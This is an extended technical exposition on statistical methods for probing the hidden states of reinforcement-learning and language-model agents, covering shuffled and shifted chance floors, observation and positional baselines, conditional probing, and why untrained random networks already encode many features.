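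The test is valid only if episodes are interchangeable. If a researcher pools episodes from early and late in training, both the hidden states and the agent's distance from the goal may change as the agent improves, which would make them correlated across the pooled episodes. Swapping episodes would break this correlation too, so the result would be significant even if the hidden state carried no information about distance within any one stage of training. Swapping only among episodes from the same stage avoids this.

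When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied session swapping to the rat basal ganglia recordings, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. They concluded that much or all of the original result might have come from drift. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. When they reanalysed their own rat recordings with session swapping, the share of action-value neurons stayed above chance in several areas, including the striatum and hippocampus.

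They also argued that swapping can be too strict. In their experiments, the better option changed sides with each new block of about forty trials. Action values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or in exact opposition, so the swapped labels still resembled the real ones. The same problem can arise with agents. If every episode starts at a maze's entrance and ends at its goal, one episode's distances predict another's well, and the swapped score will be high. The test then measures only what the hidden state adds beyond how far the episode has run.

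A correct null also cannot show which of several related variables a neuron encodes. In another simulation by Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, the neurons encoded only the probability of choosing an action, and the learner never computed action values. The standard analysis still classified 38% of the neurons as action-value neurons.

Researchers who control the environment can often avoid swapping. If the simulator draws a feature such as the colour of a cue at random, they can draw new sequences from the same generator and fit the probe to those. Harris rates this the most reliable method he tested. It works only if the agent's actions do not affect the feature, which rules out features such as the agent's position.

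### Shifting labels in time

With only one long run, there are no other episodes to swap with. A common alternative is a circular shift, which moves the labels by some number of steps and wraps the end around to the beginning. Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 4, 1, 2. The shift preserves nearly all the autocorrelation, but it joins the last label to the first, and the jump can make the shifted labels artificially hard to predict. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced many more false positives than shifts without wrapping.

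The version without wrapping removes $r$ steps from each end of one series and slides the other past it, from $r$ steps early to $r$ steps late. If $B$ is the number of positions, including the unshifted one, that give a score at least as high as the unshifted score, the test statistic is

$$u = \frac{B}{r+1}.$$

The test does not divide by all $2r+1$ positions because neighbouring shifts are nearly identical and do not count as independent draws. With $r = 19$, the unshifted score must exceed all 38 shifted scores to reach the 0.05 level. Yuan and Shou prove that this test keeps false positives at or below the chosen level if the series they shift is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Harris measured false positive rates of just under 3% at the 5% level.

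Stationarity is a plausible assumption for an agent that wanders indefinitely, but a poor one for an agent that starts at an entrance and heads for a goal. Swapping whole episodes is therefore usually better for short episodes.

### Shuffling within groups

When the cases in a dataset fall into groups, such as repeated attempts at the same task, shuffling labels only within each group preserves each group's mix of labels. The chance floor therefore still includes any score the probe gets by recognising the group.

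Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, used this method on training signals, not hidden states. A harness is the software that gives a coding agent its tools for reading files, editing code and running tests. They trained a language model on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, made through four harnesses. Each attempt has an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the average reward of a group of attempts. One version of the advantage used the average over attempts at the same task with the same harness, and another pooled all four harnesses.

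Le and colleagues then tried to predict which harness had produced an attempt from its advantage alone. They divided the tasks into five folds, kept all attempts at a task in the same fold, and measured the floor by shuffling harness labels within each task:

| Averaging | Accuracy | Shuffled floor | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across harnesses | 30.63% | 26.15% | 4.48 points (3.22 to 5.83) |
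| Within each harness | 26.41% | 26.39% | 0.02 points (−0.38 to 0.46) |

The result makes sense because the harnesses' success rates on these tasks ranged from 6.9% to 27.0%. Pooling preserves those differences in the advantages, while averaging within each harness removes them. Both versions would have seemed to carry some information about the harness when compared with a uniform guess of 25%, but the shuffled floor shows that only the pooled version detectably did.

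Shuffling within groups assumes that the cases in a group are interchangeable. This may be true of separate attempts at a task, but it isn't true of consecutive time steps. Some neuroscientists tried to control for drift by shuffling spike counts within blocks of trials, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that this still misclassified unrelated neurons. Shin and colleagues also found that it left more false positives than expected by chance in their simulations.

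### Error bars over episodes and training seeds

The same reasoning applies to error bars. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing cases from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score thousands of times. The middle 95% of those scores gives an interval, which will be much too narrow if the researcher draws single steps. Drawing whole episodes keeps correlated steps together, and is reasonable if the episodes are independent and there are enough of them to represent the agent's behaviour.

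This interval describes one trained network. Training the same architecture with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices, gives a different network and possibly a different probe score. Supporting a claim about what training does requires training with several seeds, even if one network provides thousands of episodes.

In an example from task performance, Le and colleagues trained both versions of their agent with three seeds and compared success rates on a harness that neither had used in training. Pooling across harnesses changed the success rate by +0.62, +0.05 and −0.20 percentage points, an average of +0.16. Resampling tasks while keeping the three seeds fixed gave a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.72. Treating the three differences as a sample of possible training runs instead gives a standard t-interval from about −0.9 to 1.2, which is nearly twice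 as wide.

A bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty by drawing seeds first and then episodes within each seed. With three seeds, though, only ten different combinations of seeds are possible, and one draw in nine repeats a single seed three times. Showing the score for every seed is more informative.

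## Baselines that read only the observation

Beating a correct chance floor shows that the hidden state carries information about the feature, but that information may come directly from the current observation. The network computes its hidden state from that observation, so a probe can decode most visible features from almost any network that receives them, trained or not. Elapsed time causes a similar problem. If an agent usually reaches its goal in about thirty steps, the step count alone predicts its distance from the goal fairly well. Many hidden states roughly encode elapsed time, either because the network receives the step count as an input or because a recurrent state drifts steadily after an episode begins.

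An observation baseline measures how much of a probe's score can come from the agent's observation or from other visible facts, such as the step count. The researcher fits a second probe to the same labels in the same episodes, but gives it one of these inputs instead of the agent's hidden state.

### Goal probes on a Craftax agent

In Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, an agent gathers materials, crafts tools and fights monsters to earn achievements. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for goals inside an agent with about 5 million parameters, trained on the game for a billion steps. The agent was a transformer with a buffer of past observations, so it could in principle have carried a goal from one step to the next.

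Linear probes on the agent's activity predicted with high accuracy which type of item it would next gather, which item it would next craft, and which square in view it would next interact with. Linear probes on the raw observation also had high accuracy. The best next action is often obvious from the surroundings and the inventory, so a probe can predict what the agent will do without access to any plan.

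The post concludes that the agent does not linearly represent explicit goals, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. If the observation nearly determines the next item, a probe would tie with the baseline even on an agent that did hold a goal, because the observation would leave little else to predict. A better test would compare moments when the agent had nearly identical observations but went on to do different things.

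Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activity did not make it pursue other goals. Another experiment fine-tuned copies of the agent on single objectives, such as killing cows. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent made it do as well on those objectives as the fine-tuned copies. An agent may therefore have weights tied to particular goals without a readable goal in its hidden state.

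### From the step count to the full history

A baseline can read earlier observations and actions as well as the current observation, and each addition rules out another explanation for the probe score.

| Input to the baseline probe | What a higher score from the hidden state suggests |
|---|---|
| Step count | Elapsed time does not explain the whole score |
| Current observation | The hidden state keeps something from earlier steps, or makes the current view easier to read |
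| Last $k$ observations | It keeps something from more than $k$ steps ago, or makes the recent views easier to read |
| Recent observations and past actions | A simple record of the agent's own moves does not explain the score |
| Full history of inputs | The network has made the history easier to read |
| Visible text, for language-model agents | Word overlap, tool names and similar cues do not explain the score |

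In the corridor example, a probe on the view at the junction, or on the last five views, should score about 50% if nothing in them reveals the cue. A probe on every view since the start could score 100%, because the first view contains the coloured square. This is higher than the hidden state's 95%, but it doesn't count against the agent, which can do no better than remember what it saw. For a memory feature, the probe on the full history measures how much there was to remember, and the shorter baselines measure how much the agent could get without remembering.

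Past actions matter most for features such as position. If every episode starts in the same cell and no walls interfere, adding up the moves gives the agent's exact location. A probe that decodes position from the hidden state may then be reading a running total of moves rather than a map of the environment. The baseline should include only actions that could have affected the hidden state, either as inputs to the network or by changing its observations.

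### An action that leaves the input

Sometimes a feature is easy to decode only while it is in the input. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) studied a 192-unit recurrent network that predicted a four-channel signal. The network's action was added to one channel, and a gate alternately turned the action on and off. A linear probe for whether the network was currently acting was right 70% of the time. Ye attributes this to the current observation, which contains the action's effect while the network acts.

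Ye then tested whether the network retained a record of its action after the action stopped. The probe had to tell whether the network was acting, had acted within the last 50 steps, or had been quiet for longer. It identified only 12.3% of the "recently acted" cases, even though an extra objective had trained the network to encode the three categories. The network could still use its actions to predict the signal, so Ye argues that using information about an action is separate from holding it in a readable form.

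The share of cases found rose to 56.5% when Ye added one more input, a running trace of the action's size:

$$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,|a_t|.$$

Ye interprets this as an explicit self-representation. But the trace is a memory of recent action, computed outside the network and supplied to it at every step. Fifty steps after the action stops, the trace still has about 8% of its value, so the answer is again partly in the current input. A probe on the trace alone would show how much the network adds. The 12.3% also has no fixed chance floor, because a probe can score low on one category by rarely choosing it. These figures come from a single training seed.

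### Giving the baseline an equally strong probe

A weak baseline probe exaggerates the hidden state's advantage over the observation. Suppose a door is open exactly when a lever and a switch are in the same position, and the agent can see both. If all four combinations are equally common, ordinary logistic regression on the two positions gives each answer a probability of one half. A nonlinear layer, even one with random weights, can turn the same two positions into values that a linear probe can use. A linear probe would then be much more accurate on the hidden state than on the observation, even though the agent needs no memory to know whether the door is open.

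The format of the observation can have the same effect. A grid world might code an empty cell as 1, a wall as 2 and a door as 4. A linear probe on those codes must treat a door as twice a wall. Giving each object type its own yes-or-no input avoids this. Camera images are harder still, since a linear probe on pixels cannot detect an object that moves around the frame.

The baseline probe should have the same training episodes, split and tuning effort as the hidden-state probe, and researchers should try a linear and a nonlinear version of each. If the hidden-state probe does better only when both probes are linear, the network has probably made the observation easier to read. If it still does better than a strong nonlinear probe on the current observation, memory becomes a more plausible explanation, though the baseline probe may have had too little data to learn the necessary computation.

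### Adding the hidden state to the baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden state's score can mislead even when the probes are equally strong. Suppose a feature is the colour of a door, which is red or blue with equal frequency and in view on 60% of steps. A probe on the observation is right on all of those steps and on half of the rest, so it scores 80%. If the hidden state carries the colour only when the door is out of view, a probe on it scores 70%. The difference is −10 points, even though the hidden state carries the colour on every step where the observation doesn't show it.

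Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a comparison that avoids this problem. They fit one probe to the baseline $B$ joined to the hidden state $h$, and another to the baseline joined to a vector of zeros:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; h]) - \text{score}([B; 0]).$$

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, so the second probe could receive $B$ alone instead. In the door example the joint probe scores 100%, so the gain is 20 points. The gain is the same whether or not the hidden state repeats what is already visible.

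Hewitt and colleagues applied this to language models, using word vectors that ignore context as the baseline. With simple subtraction, the first of ELMo's two contextual layers carried 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the baseline, and the second carried 0.16. With the conditional comparison, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, another language model, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into deeper layers than it appeared to with subtraction. For named entities and sentiment, the pattern was the same with both comparisons.

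### Easier to read, but no more information

A positive gain need not mean that the hidden state contains additional information. Because computation cannot add information, a recurrent agent's hidden state tells us nothing about the feature $T$ beyond what its input history does:

$$I(T; h_t \mid o_{1:t}) = 0.$$

If the network also receives its past actions or rewards, they belong in the history too.

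Hewitt and colleagues compare the network's work to decrypting a document, which adds no information but makes the document readable. They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. If $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B)$ is the lowest average log loss that any permitted probe can reach from $B$, the conditional gain estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, h).$$

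When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this quantity is ordinary conditional mutual information, which is zero if $B$ is the full history. With linear probes it can be positive even then, because the network may have done a computation that the probe cannot do. In the door example with the lever and switch, the hidden state passes the conditional test against the current observation without any memory.

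Researchers can separate memory from this kind of recoding by comparing only steps with exactly the same current observation. A probe on that observation, however powerful, must give the same output for all of these steps, so a hidden state that distinguishes them must contain information from earlier steps. This works best in grid worlds, where views repeat. Exact matches may be too rare with camera images.

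Another approach is to probe the network just before and just after its memory. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, with agents in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds with hidden goals and rules. Some agents learned from reward alone. Others, trained with a method called STRAT, also predicted a short description of their own state, including their position, current subgoal and inventory. The researchers trained ten seeds for each method and saved each agent at 40 evenly spaced points in training.

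Two vectors were examined at every checkpoint: the encoding of the current step, which combined a 5×5 view with the agent's heading, previous action, previous reward and progress through the episode, and the output of the memory network, which could also draw on earlier steps. A difference between the methods arose in the memory network if it appears only in the memory output, and earlier if it already appears in the encoding. The encoding is a stricter baseline than the raw observation because the network has already processed the observation to produce it. But that processing is learned, so a feature missing from the encoding may still have been visible in the observation.

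Nasir and colleagues measured description length and found that target visibility and the current subgoal became easier to extract as STRAT agents trained, while agents trained on reward alone showed no comparable improvement. Even a feature of the current view can therefore be hard to extract if the network doesn't preserve it. The subgoal result is less surprising, since STRAT trained its agents to report the subgoal. The paper's discussion of these results doesn't compare the encoding with the memory output, so it's unclear whether memory produced the difference.

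### Position and visible text in a tool-using agent

For language-model agents, the visible input includes all the text so far, and even the order of events can be a strong baseline. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, probed the open-weight model Qwen3-32B while it handled simulated retail customer service, calling software tools to look up users and orders. The probe had to predict whether a later call depended on an earlier one, for instance by using a customer number that the earlier call had returned.

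The data contained 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs. For each pair, the probe received the model's activity at the end of both calls, a total of 10,240 numbers. Sun and Kazakov tested every run with a probe fitted only to the other runs. The probe's AUROC was 0.869, while the best of 500 probes on shuffled labels reached 0.565.

The positional baseline reached much of that score without using the model. Its five inputs were the position of each of the two calls in the sequence, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and the later call's position as a fraction of that total. It scored 0.792 because retail tasks tend to follow the same order of finding the user, fetching the order, and then changing or cancelling it. A nonlinear probe on the same five numbers scored 0.781, so the baseline's score was not limited by its linear form.

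| Probe input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five positional features | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Position and a random network's activity | 0.738 |
| Position and the trained model's activity | 0.869 |

Adding the trained model's activity to the position baseline raised the score by 0.078 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.127). The gain was about half as large over the baseline with tool names (0.041) and the one with text overlap (0.039). The probe still scored 0.774 on pairs with the same two tool names, so its performance did not come only from which tools tend to go together.

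The text baseline is weaker than it sounds. Sun and Kazakov labelled a pair as dependent when a string of at least four characters from the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's arguments. A program that applied this rule to the visible text would score 1, so the hidden states cannot contain information about these labels that the text lacks. The results show that the dependency is easier to read from the hidden states than from position and some simple text features.

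The activity of a network with the same architecture but random weights scored 0.755 by itself. Joining it to the positional features gave 0.738, which is 0.053 lower than position alone. A probe could ignore the extra inputs, so the drop must come from fitting thousands of additional weights to limited data. Sun and Kazakov subtract 0.738 from 0.869 and attribute the difference, 0.131, to training. That difference includes the 0.053 drop from adding random activity, so the 0.078 gain over position alone is a safer estimate of what the trained model adds.

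The gain from hidden states also depends on how predictable the order of calls is. Sun and Kazakov repeated the test for indirect dependencies, where one call affects another through calls in between. Hidden states beat position by 0.155 on the retail tasks, averaged over three seeds, and by 0.060 on ComplexFuncBench, where position alone scored 0.872. On TaskBench, where the model writes its whole plan at once, position scored 0.891 and hidden states had no detectable advantage. Part of this pattern arises because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement.

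Sun and Kazakov also edited the activity at the earlier call. This slightly shifted a probe's later reading, but it never changed the model's next tool call.

### Predicting an agent's failure from the length of its run

A baseline can also predict better than the hidden state and still give no information about the question of interest. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined probes and other methods for predicting during a run whether a language-model agent will fail. Researchers usually pool runs from many tasks and compute one AUROC, so a predictor can do well just by recognising hard tasks.

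They give an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. If a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but among attempts at the same task it is exactly 0.5. More generally,

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $w$ is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. In their datasets $w$ was at most 0.00068, so the pooled score was almost entirely a comparison between different tasks or models. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

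In the hidden-state test, Laguna-XS.2, an open-weight language model, made ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. Linear probes were fitted to its 2,048-dimensional activity after one, three, five and ten turns. The baseline used only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns. It beat the best hidden-state probe at every point, by 0.029 to 0.093 in pooled AUROC.

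Within a task, the length baseline's AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. The hidden-state probes averaged 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. The test had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but it could have missed a weaker signal. Across the two models tested, the hidden states encoded run length with an R² of up to 0.98 and the software repository almost perfectly. Run length and repository both help to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

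In another of their datasets, which contained 6,727 runs by 17 models, subtraction and conditional comparison gave results of opposite sign. A predictor based on the results of the same model's other attempts at a task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and one based on the current run alone had 0.726. Subtracting the first from the second gives the current run a score of −0.168. A predictor using both sources reached 0.923, so in the conditional comparison the current run added 0.029.

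Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that measuring elapsed time as a fraction of a run can leak information about the rest of the run. One published method predicts a quarter of the way through, a point that can be identified only after the run ends. Their reconstruction of this method scored 0.630 at the quarter point and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of data. The run's final length alone scored 0.614. Probes of an agent's hidden state have the same problem if researchers sample the state halfway to the goal, because the number of steps taken then reveals the number remaining.

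## Why an untrained network already encodes its environment

Untrained networks often produce high probe scores, as in Sun and Kazakov's test, for two main reasons. A wide layer of random units computes so many different functions of the input that a weighted sum of them can match almost any smooth feature. In a recurrent network, random weights can also preserve some information about earlier observations.

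### Many random functions of one input

Suppose an agent's input is its position along a corridor, a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a probe has to predict the brightness of the light at that point. The brightness rises and falls several times along the corridor, but a linear probe on $x$ can only fit a straight line. If we first pass $x$ through 200 random units, each computing $\cos(\omega x + b)$ with its own random frequency $\omega$ and offset $b$, the probe has 200 waves whose weighted sum can follow the brightness closely. All the information about the light is in the weights the probe learns, because the random units were set without it.

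This effect has been a deliberate engineering method since 2007, when Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed random layers as a substitute for a slower technique. A kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine makes predictions by weighting its training examples by their similarity to the new input. This can be accurate, but it is slow with many examples. Rahimi and Recht instead computed $D$ random features, in one version

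$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big[\cos(\omega_1^\top x + b_1), \dots, \cos(\omega_D^\top x + b_D)\big],$$

with frequencies drawn from a distribution that makes $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$ approximately equal to $\kappa(x, x')$. A linear regression on these features then does nearly the same job as the kernel machine.

On census data with 18,000 examples, regression on cosines with 500 random frequencies had an error of 5% after 36 seconds of training, compared with 9% after 13 minutes for an exact kernel machine. On a forest-cover dataset, random cosines did much worse than the exact method, with an error of 11.6% against 2.2%, even with 5,000 frequencies. Rahimi and Recht found that random cosines suit tasks that mostly require interpolating between examples, and are weaker on tasks that require memorising many local details.

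### How many random units are enough

Kutluozen and colleagues turn this into a proposition about probes. Let $z_1(x), \dots, z_k(x)$ be the features, and let $f(x)$ be the activity of $d$ random units, where unit $i$ outputs $\psi_{\omega_i}(x)/\sqrt{d}$. The proposition makes four assumptions:

- The inputs come from a compact set, which for ordinary vectors means a closed and bounded region.
- The parameters $\omega_i$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $|\psi_\omega(x)|$ never exceeds a constant $K$.
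- The average of $\psi_\omega(x)\,\psi_\omega(x')$ over that distribution is a continuous kernel $\kappa(x, x')$.
- Each feature belongs to the kernel's function space with a norm of at most $R$. This means we can write it as a weighted average over all possible random units, $z_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$, with $\mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta_j(\omega)^2] \le R^2$.

Then for any error $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, if

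$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

there is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a matrix $W$ of probe weights for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert W f(x) - z(x) \rVert^2\big] \le \epsilon.$$

In words, if a layer has enough random units, some linear probe can read all $k$ features from it as accurately as we like.

To prove this, we give unit $i$ a weight proportional to $\beta_j(\omega_i)$, so the probe's output is an average of $d$ independent terms, each with the correct mean. The expected squared error of that average is at most $K^2R^2/d$ for each feature, or $kK^2R^2/d$ in total. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, then gives the factor of $\delta$.

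The constant $R$ measures how hard it is to represent a feature with a given kind of random unit. With one feature, $K = R = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the proposition shows that 400 units are enough. If the feature varies much more sharply than the units typically do, so that $R = 10$, the number rises to 40,000. Fewer units may also be enough in either case.

The proposition shows that suitable probe weights exist, but a probe trained on a limited number of episodes may not find them. It also assumes that the network's units are independent, which is true of a single wide random layer but not exactly true of a deep random network. Finally, each feature must be a function of the network's input. If the network has no recurrence, a probe can't decode a cue that has left the agent's view, however wide the network is.

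### Traces of old observations

A recurrent network can carry such a cue without any training. The simplest case is a linear network,

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + U o_t,$$

where $A$ contains random recurrent weights and $U$ contains random input weights. If we substitute the same equation for $h_{t-1}$, then for $h_{t-2}$, and so on, we get

$$h_t = U o_t + A U o_{t-1} + A^2 U o_{t-2} + A^3 U o_{t-3} + \dots$$

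Every past observation is still in the sum, multiplied by $A$ once for each step since it arrived. If all the eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude less than 1, the powers of $A$ shrink towards zero, and so do the contributions of old observations.

With a single unit, $A$ is just a number. Suppose it is 0.9, and the cue is +1 for red or −1 for blue, followed by observations of zero. After 20 steps the unit holds 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, if the cue was red, and about −0.12 if it was blue. A probe can therefore always identify the cue from the sign.

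Noise can hide this difference. If every later observation adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise accumulated in the unit has a standard deviation of about 0.11 after 20 steps. The sign then gives the correct colour 86% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per step, it is right only 54% of the time.

For an agent, this noise is mostly variation in what it observes after the cue. A grey corridor that looks the same in every episode adds the same amount to the hidden state after red as after blue, so it doesn't hide the cue. Ten steps of varied scenery might hide it completely. Most agents have nonlinear networks, but these often behave roughly linearly when their activity is small, so a probe can decode a cue from an untrained recurrent cell on some memory tasks.

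### How much a random network can remember

In *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger (2001) used these traces to process signals, keeping the recurrent weights random and training only a readout. If the readout is linear, training it is the same procedure as fitting a linear probe to an untrained recurrent network.

Jaeger also introduced a measure of how much such a network remembers. Feed it one random number per step, independent of all the others, and fit a separate linear readout for each delay. If $m_\tau$ is the R² for recovering the number from $\tau$ steps ago, the memory capacity is the sum over all delays, and for a network of $N$ units

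$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} m_\tau \le N.$$

The limit exists because the past inputs are uncorrelated, and linear readouts of $N$ numbers can account for at most $N$ uncorrelated quantities. The same limit applies when each observation contains several numbers, so a 200-unit network that receives 25 independently varying numbers per step can retain at most eight steps in full.

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023) explain in *Memory of recurrent networks* that a linear network with randomly drawn weights and no noise reaches the full capacity of $N$ with probability one. But White, Lee and Sompolinsky found in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that much of this capacity can be unusable. In large networks with Gaussian random weights, recovering the oldest inputs requires readout weights that grow exponentially with the network's size. A little noise makes these inputs unrecoverable,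 and in simulations with noise the capacity did not grow in proportion to the number of units.

Memory capacity grew in proportion to network size for orthogonal weights, which rotate the hidden state and then shrink it slightly, provided that noise decreased as the network grew. These networks had an optimal rate of shrinking, because noise hides old inputs if the state shrinks too fast, and traces of very old inputs interfere with recent ones if it barely shrinks.

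Ballarin and colleagues attribute many published reports of low capacity to numerical errors in measuring it. They also criticise attempts to raise a linear network's capacity through choices such as sparser weights, because that capacity is already at its maximum. For probing, however, the lower measured capacity may be more relevant. Probes are usually fitted with limited data and a penalty on large weights, so they can't recover a trace that requires enormous weights, even if the trace exists mathematically. An untrained network's usable memory can therefore be much shorter than $N$ steps, and it depends on how the initial weights are chosen.

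### Keeping a cue and computing with it

An old cue is easy to recover because it is already one of the terms in the unrolled sum. Other features of the history, such as parity, require computation. Suppose an agent sees $n$ cues $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ in a row, each red (+1) or blue (−1). Their parity is the product $b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n$, which is +1 if the number of blue cues is even and −1 if it is odd.

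If the cues are independent and equally likely to be red or blue, parity is uncorrelated with any single cue. Even someone who knows all but one of the cues can only guess the parity. The hidden state of a linear recurrent network contains only weighted sums of the cues, so the best linear prediction of parity from it has an R² of zero, however many units the network has.

Nonlinear units help when there are few cues, as with the door that is open when a lever and a switch match, which is parity with two inputs. But the difficulty grows quickly with the number of cues. With 20 cues, there are about a million parity products, one for each subset of the cues, all uncorrelated with each other. The argument that limits memory capacity also applies here, so their R² values add up to at most $N$. For a network with 200 units, the average is at most 0.0002. Random networks with fading memory also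 tend to favour single recent cues over products of many old ones.

A network can track whether it has seen an odd or even number of blue cues with a single value that it flips at each one, although reinforcement learning may not find this solution. Training can therefore make a very large difference to how well a probe decodes parity, but it may add almost nothing for a recent cue.

| Feature | Relation to the inputs | Likely score from a random network |
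|---|---|---|
| Position of a large visible object | Smooth function of the current observation | High if the network is wide enough |
| Cue from a few steps ago | Linear in the history | High unless varied observations hide it |
| Position worked out from past moves, with no walls | Sum of past actions | Good in short episodes if the network receives its actions, worse in long ones |
| Whether two past cues matched | Product of two inputs | Depends on the delay and on the nonlinearity |
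| Parity of 20 cues | Product of 20 inputs | Close to zero |

A researcher who wants to know whether training produced memory should therefore avoid features that a random network already retains. A cue from three steps ago is a poor choice because the untrained network already scores high on it, which leaves little room for training to improve the score. Better tests use a longer delay filled with varied observations, or a feature that combines several past events. The task must also give the agent a reason to track the feature. Otherwise, low scores from both the trained and untrained networks are weak evidence of what the agent can learn.

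### When random and trained networks tie

Kutluozen and colleagues tested how wide a network has to be before random features are enough, using a simulation with two features drawn uniformly from a square. A fixed layer of 256 random cosines turned each pair of values into an input, and a two-layer network turned that input into a hidden state of between 4 and 1,024 numbers. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained for 2,000 steps, together with a linear readout, to output the two features. Some of the trained networks had weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training.

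The ordinary probe score, which the paper calls forward R², rose with width in the random networks, reaching nearly 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, it no longer separated random networks from trained ones. Many agents have hidden states at least this large, though their features are often harder to read than these two.

The paper proposes three further measurements. **Reverse R²** swaps the roles of the feature and the hidden state. It is the share of the hidden state's variance that a linear function of the features can predict:

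$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

where $W_{\text{rev}}$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and constant. Suppose a hidden state has ten numbers with equal variance, two of which are the features themselves and eight of which are uncorrelated with them. Forward R² is 1, because a probe can simply copy the two numbers, but reverse R² is only 2/10, or 0.2.

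**Spectral concentration** measures whether the features lie along the directions in which the hidden state varies most, called its leading principal components. The researcher keeps as many of these components as there are independent features, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each one's variance that a linear function of the features explains.

**Transfer** tests whether a probe fitted under one condition works under another. In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted the probe to points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out.

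At a width of 1,024, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse R² separated random from trained networks most clearly. The other two measures worked better in narrower networks. For example, spectral concentration in random networks was 0.16 at a width of 4 but 0.31 at a width of 64.

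Weight decay is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two trained networks. The readout needs large weights to recover a feature that lies along a direction in which the hidden state barely varies. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours networks in which the features account for most of the variance.

These measures show how much of the hidden state the features occupy, which forward R² can't, but they don't directly show whether training put the features there. An agent that tracks fifty things can devote only a small share of its hidden state's variance to most of them, so a learned feature can have a low reverse R². For $r$ independent features, reverse R² also can't exceed the share of variance in the $r$ leading principal components, so the paper also reports it as a fraction of this ceiling.

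### The same measures on image networks

Kutluozen and colleagues then compared DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained image network, with copies that had random weights. The probe predicted the positions of the four people and two animals in each drawn scene.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the probe. With the same fixed penalty on large probe weights, forward R² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for a random one. But activity in the random networks had 14 to 29 times less variance, so their probes needed larger weights and the penalty lowered their scores more. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66, which removed more than half of the gap.

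Random networks did best on large objects. With the fixed penalty, the random copy of DINOv3 had an R² of 0.41 for the positions of people and 0.17 for the smaller animals. On simpler images of a single cartoon face, the random copy matched the pretrained network for the face's position, size and skin colour, with R² above 0.85. It reached at most 0.23 for eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, where the pretrained network scored between 0.67 and 0.99. For positions in the larger scenes, a random ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored slightly higher than the trained version, with an R² of 0.95 against 0.93.

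Reverse R² in those scenes was 0.19 for pretrained DINOv3 and 0.02 for a random copy, or 31% and 4% of their ceilings. Five other pretrained transformers also scored higher than their random versions. To test transfer, Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same layouts in an underwater style and a Western style, then fitted each probe on one style and tested it on the other. Predicted and true positions correlated at 0.46 for pretrained DINOv3 and 0.10 for a random copy. For CLIP, another image network, the difference was small (0.34 against 0.31), and the random ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one.

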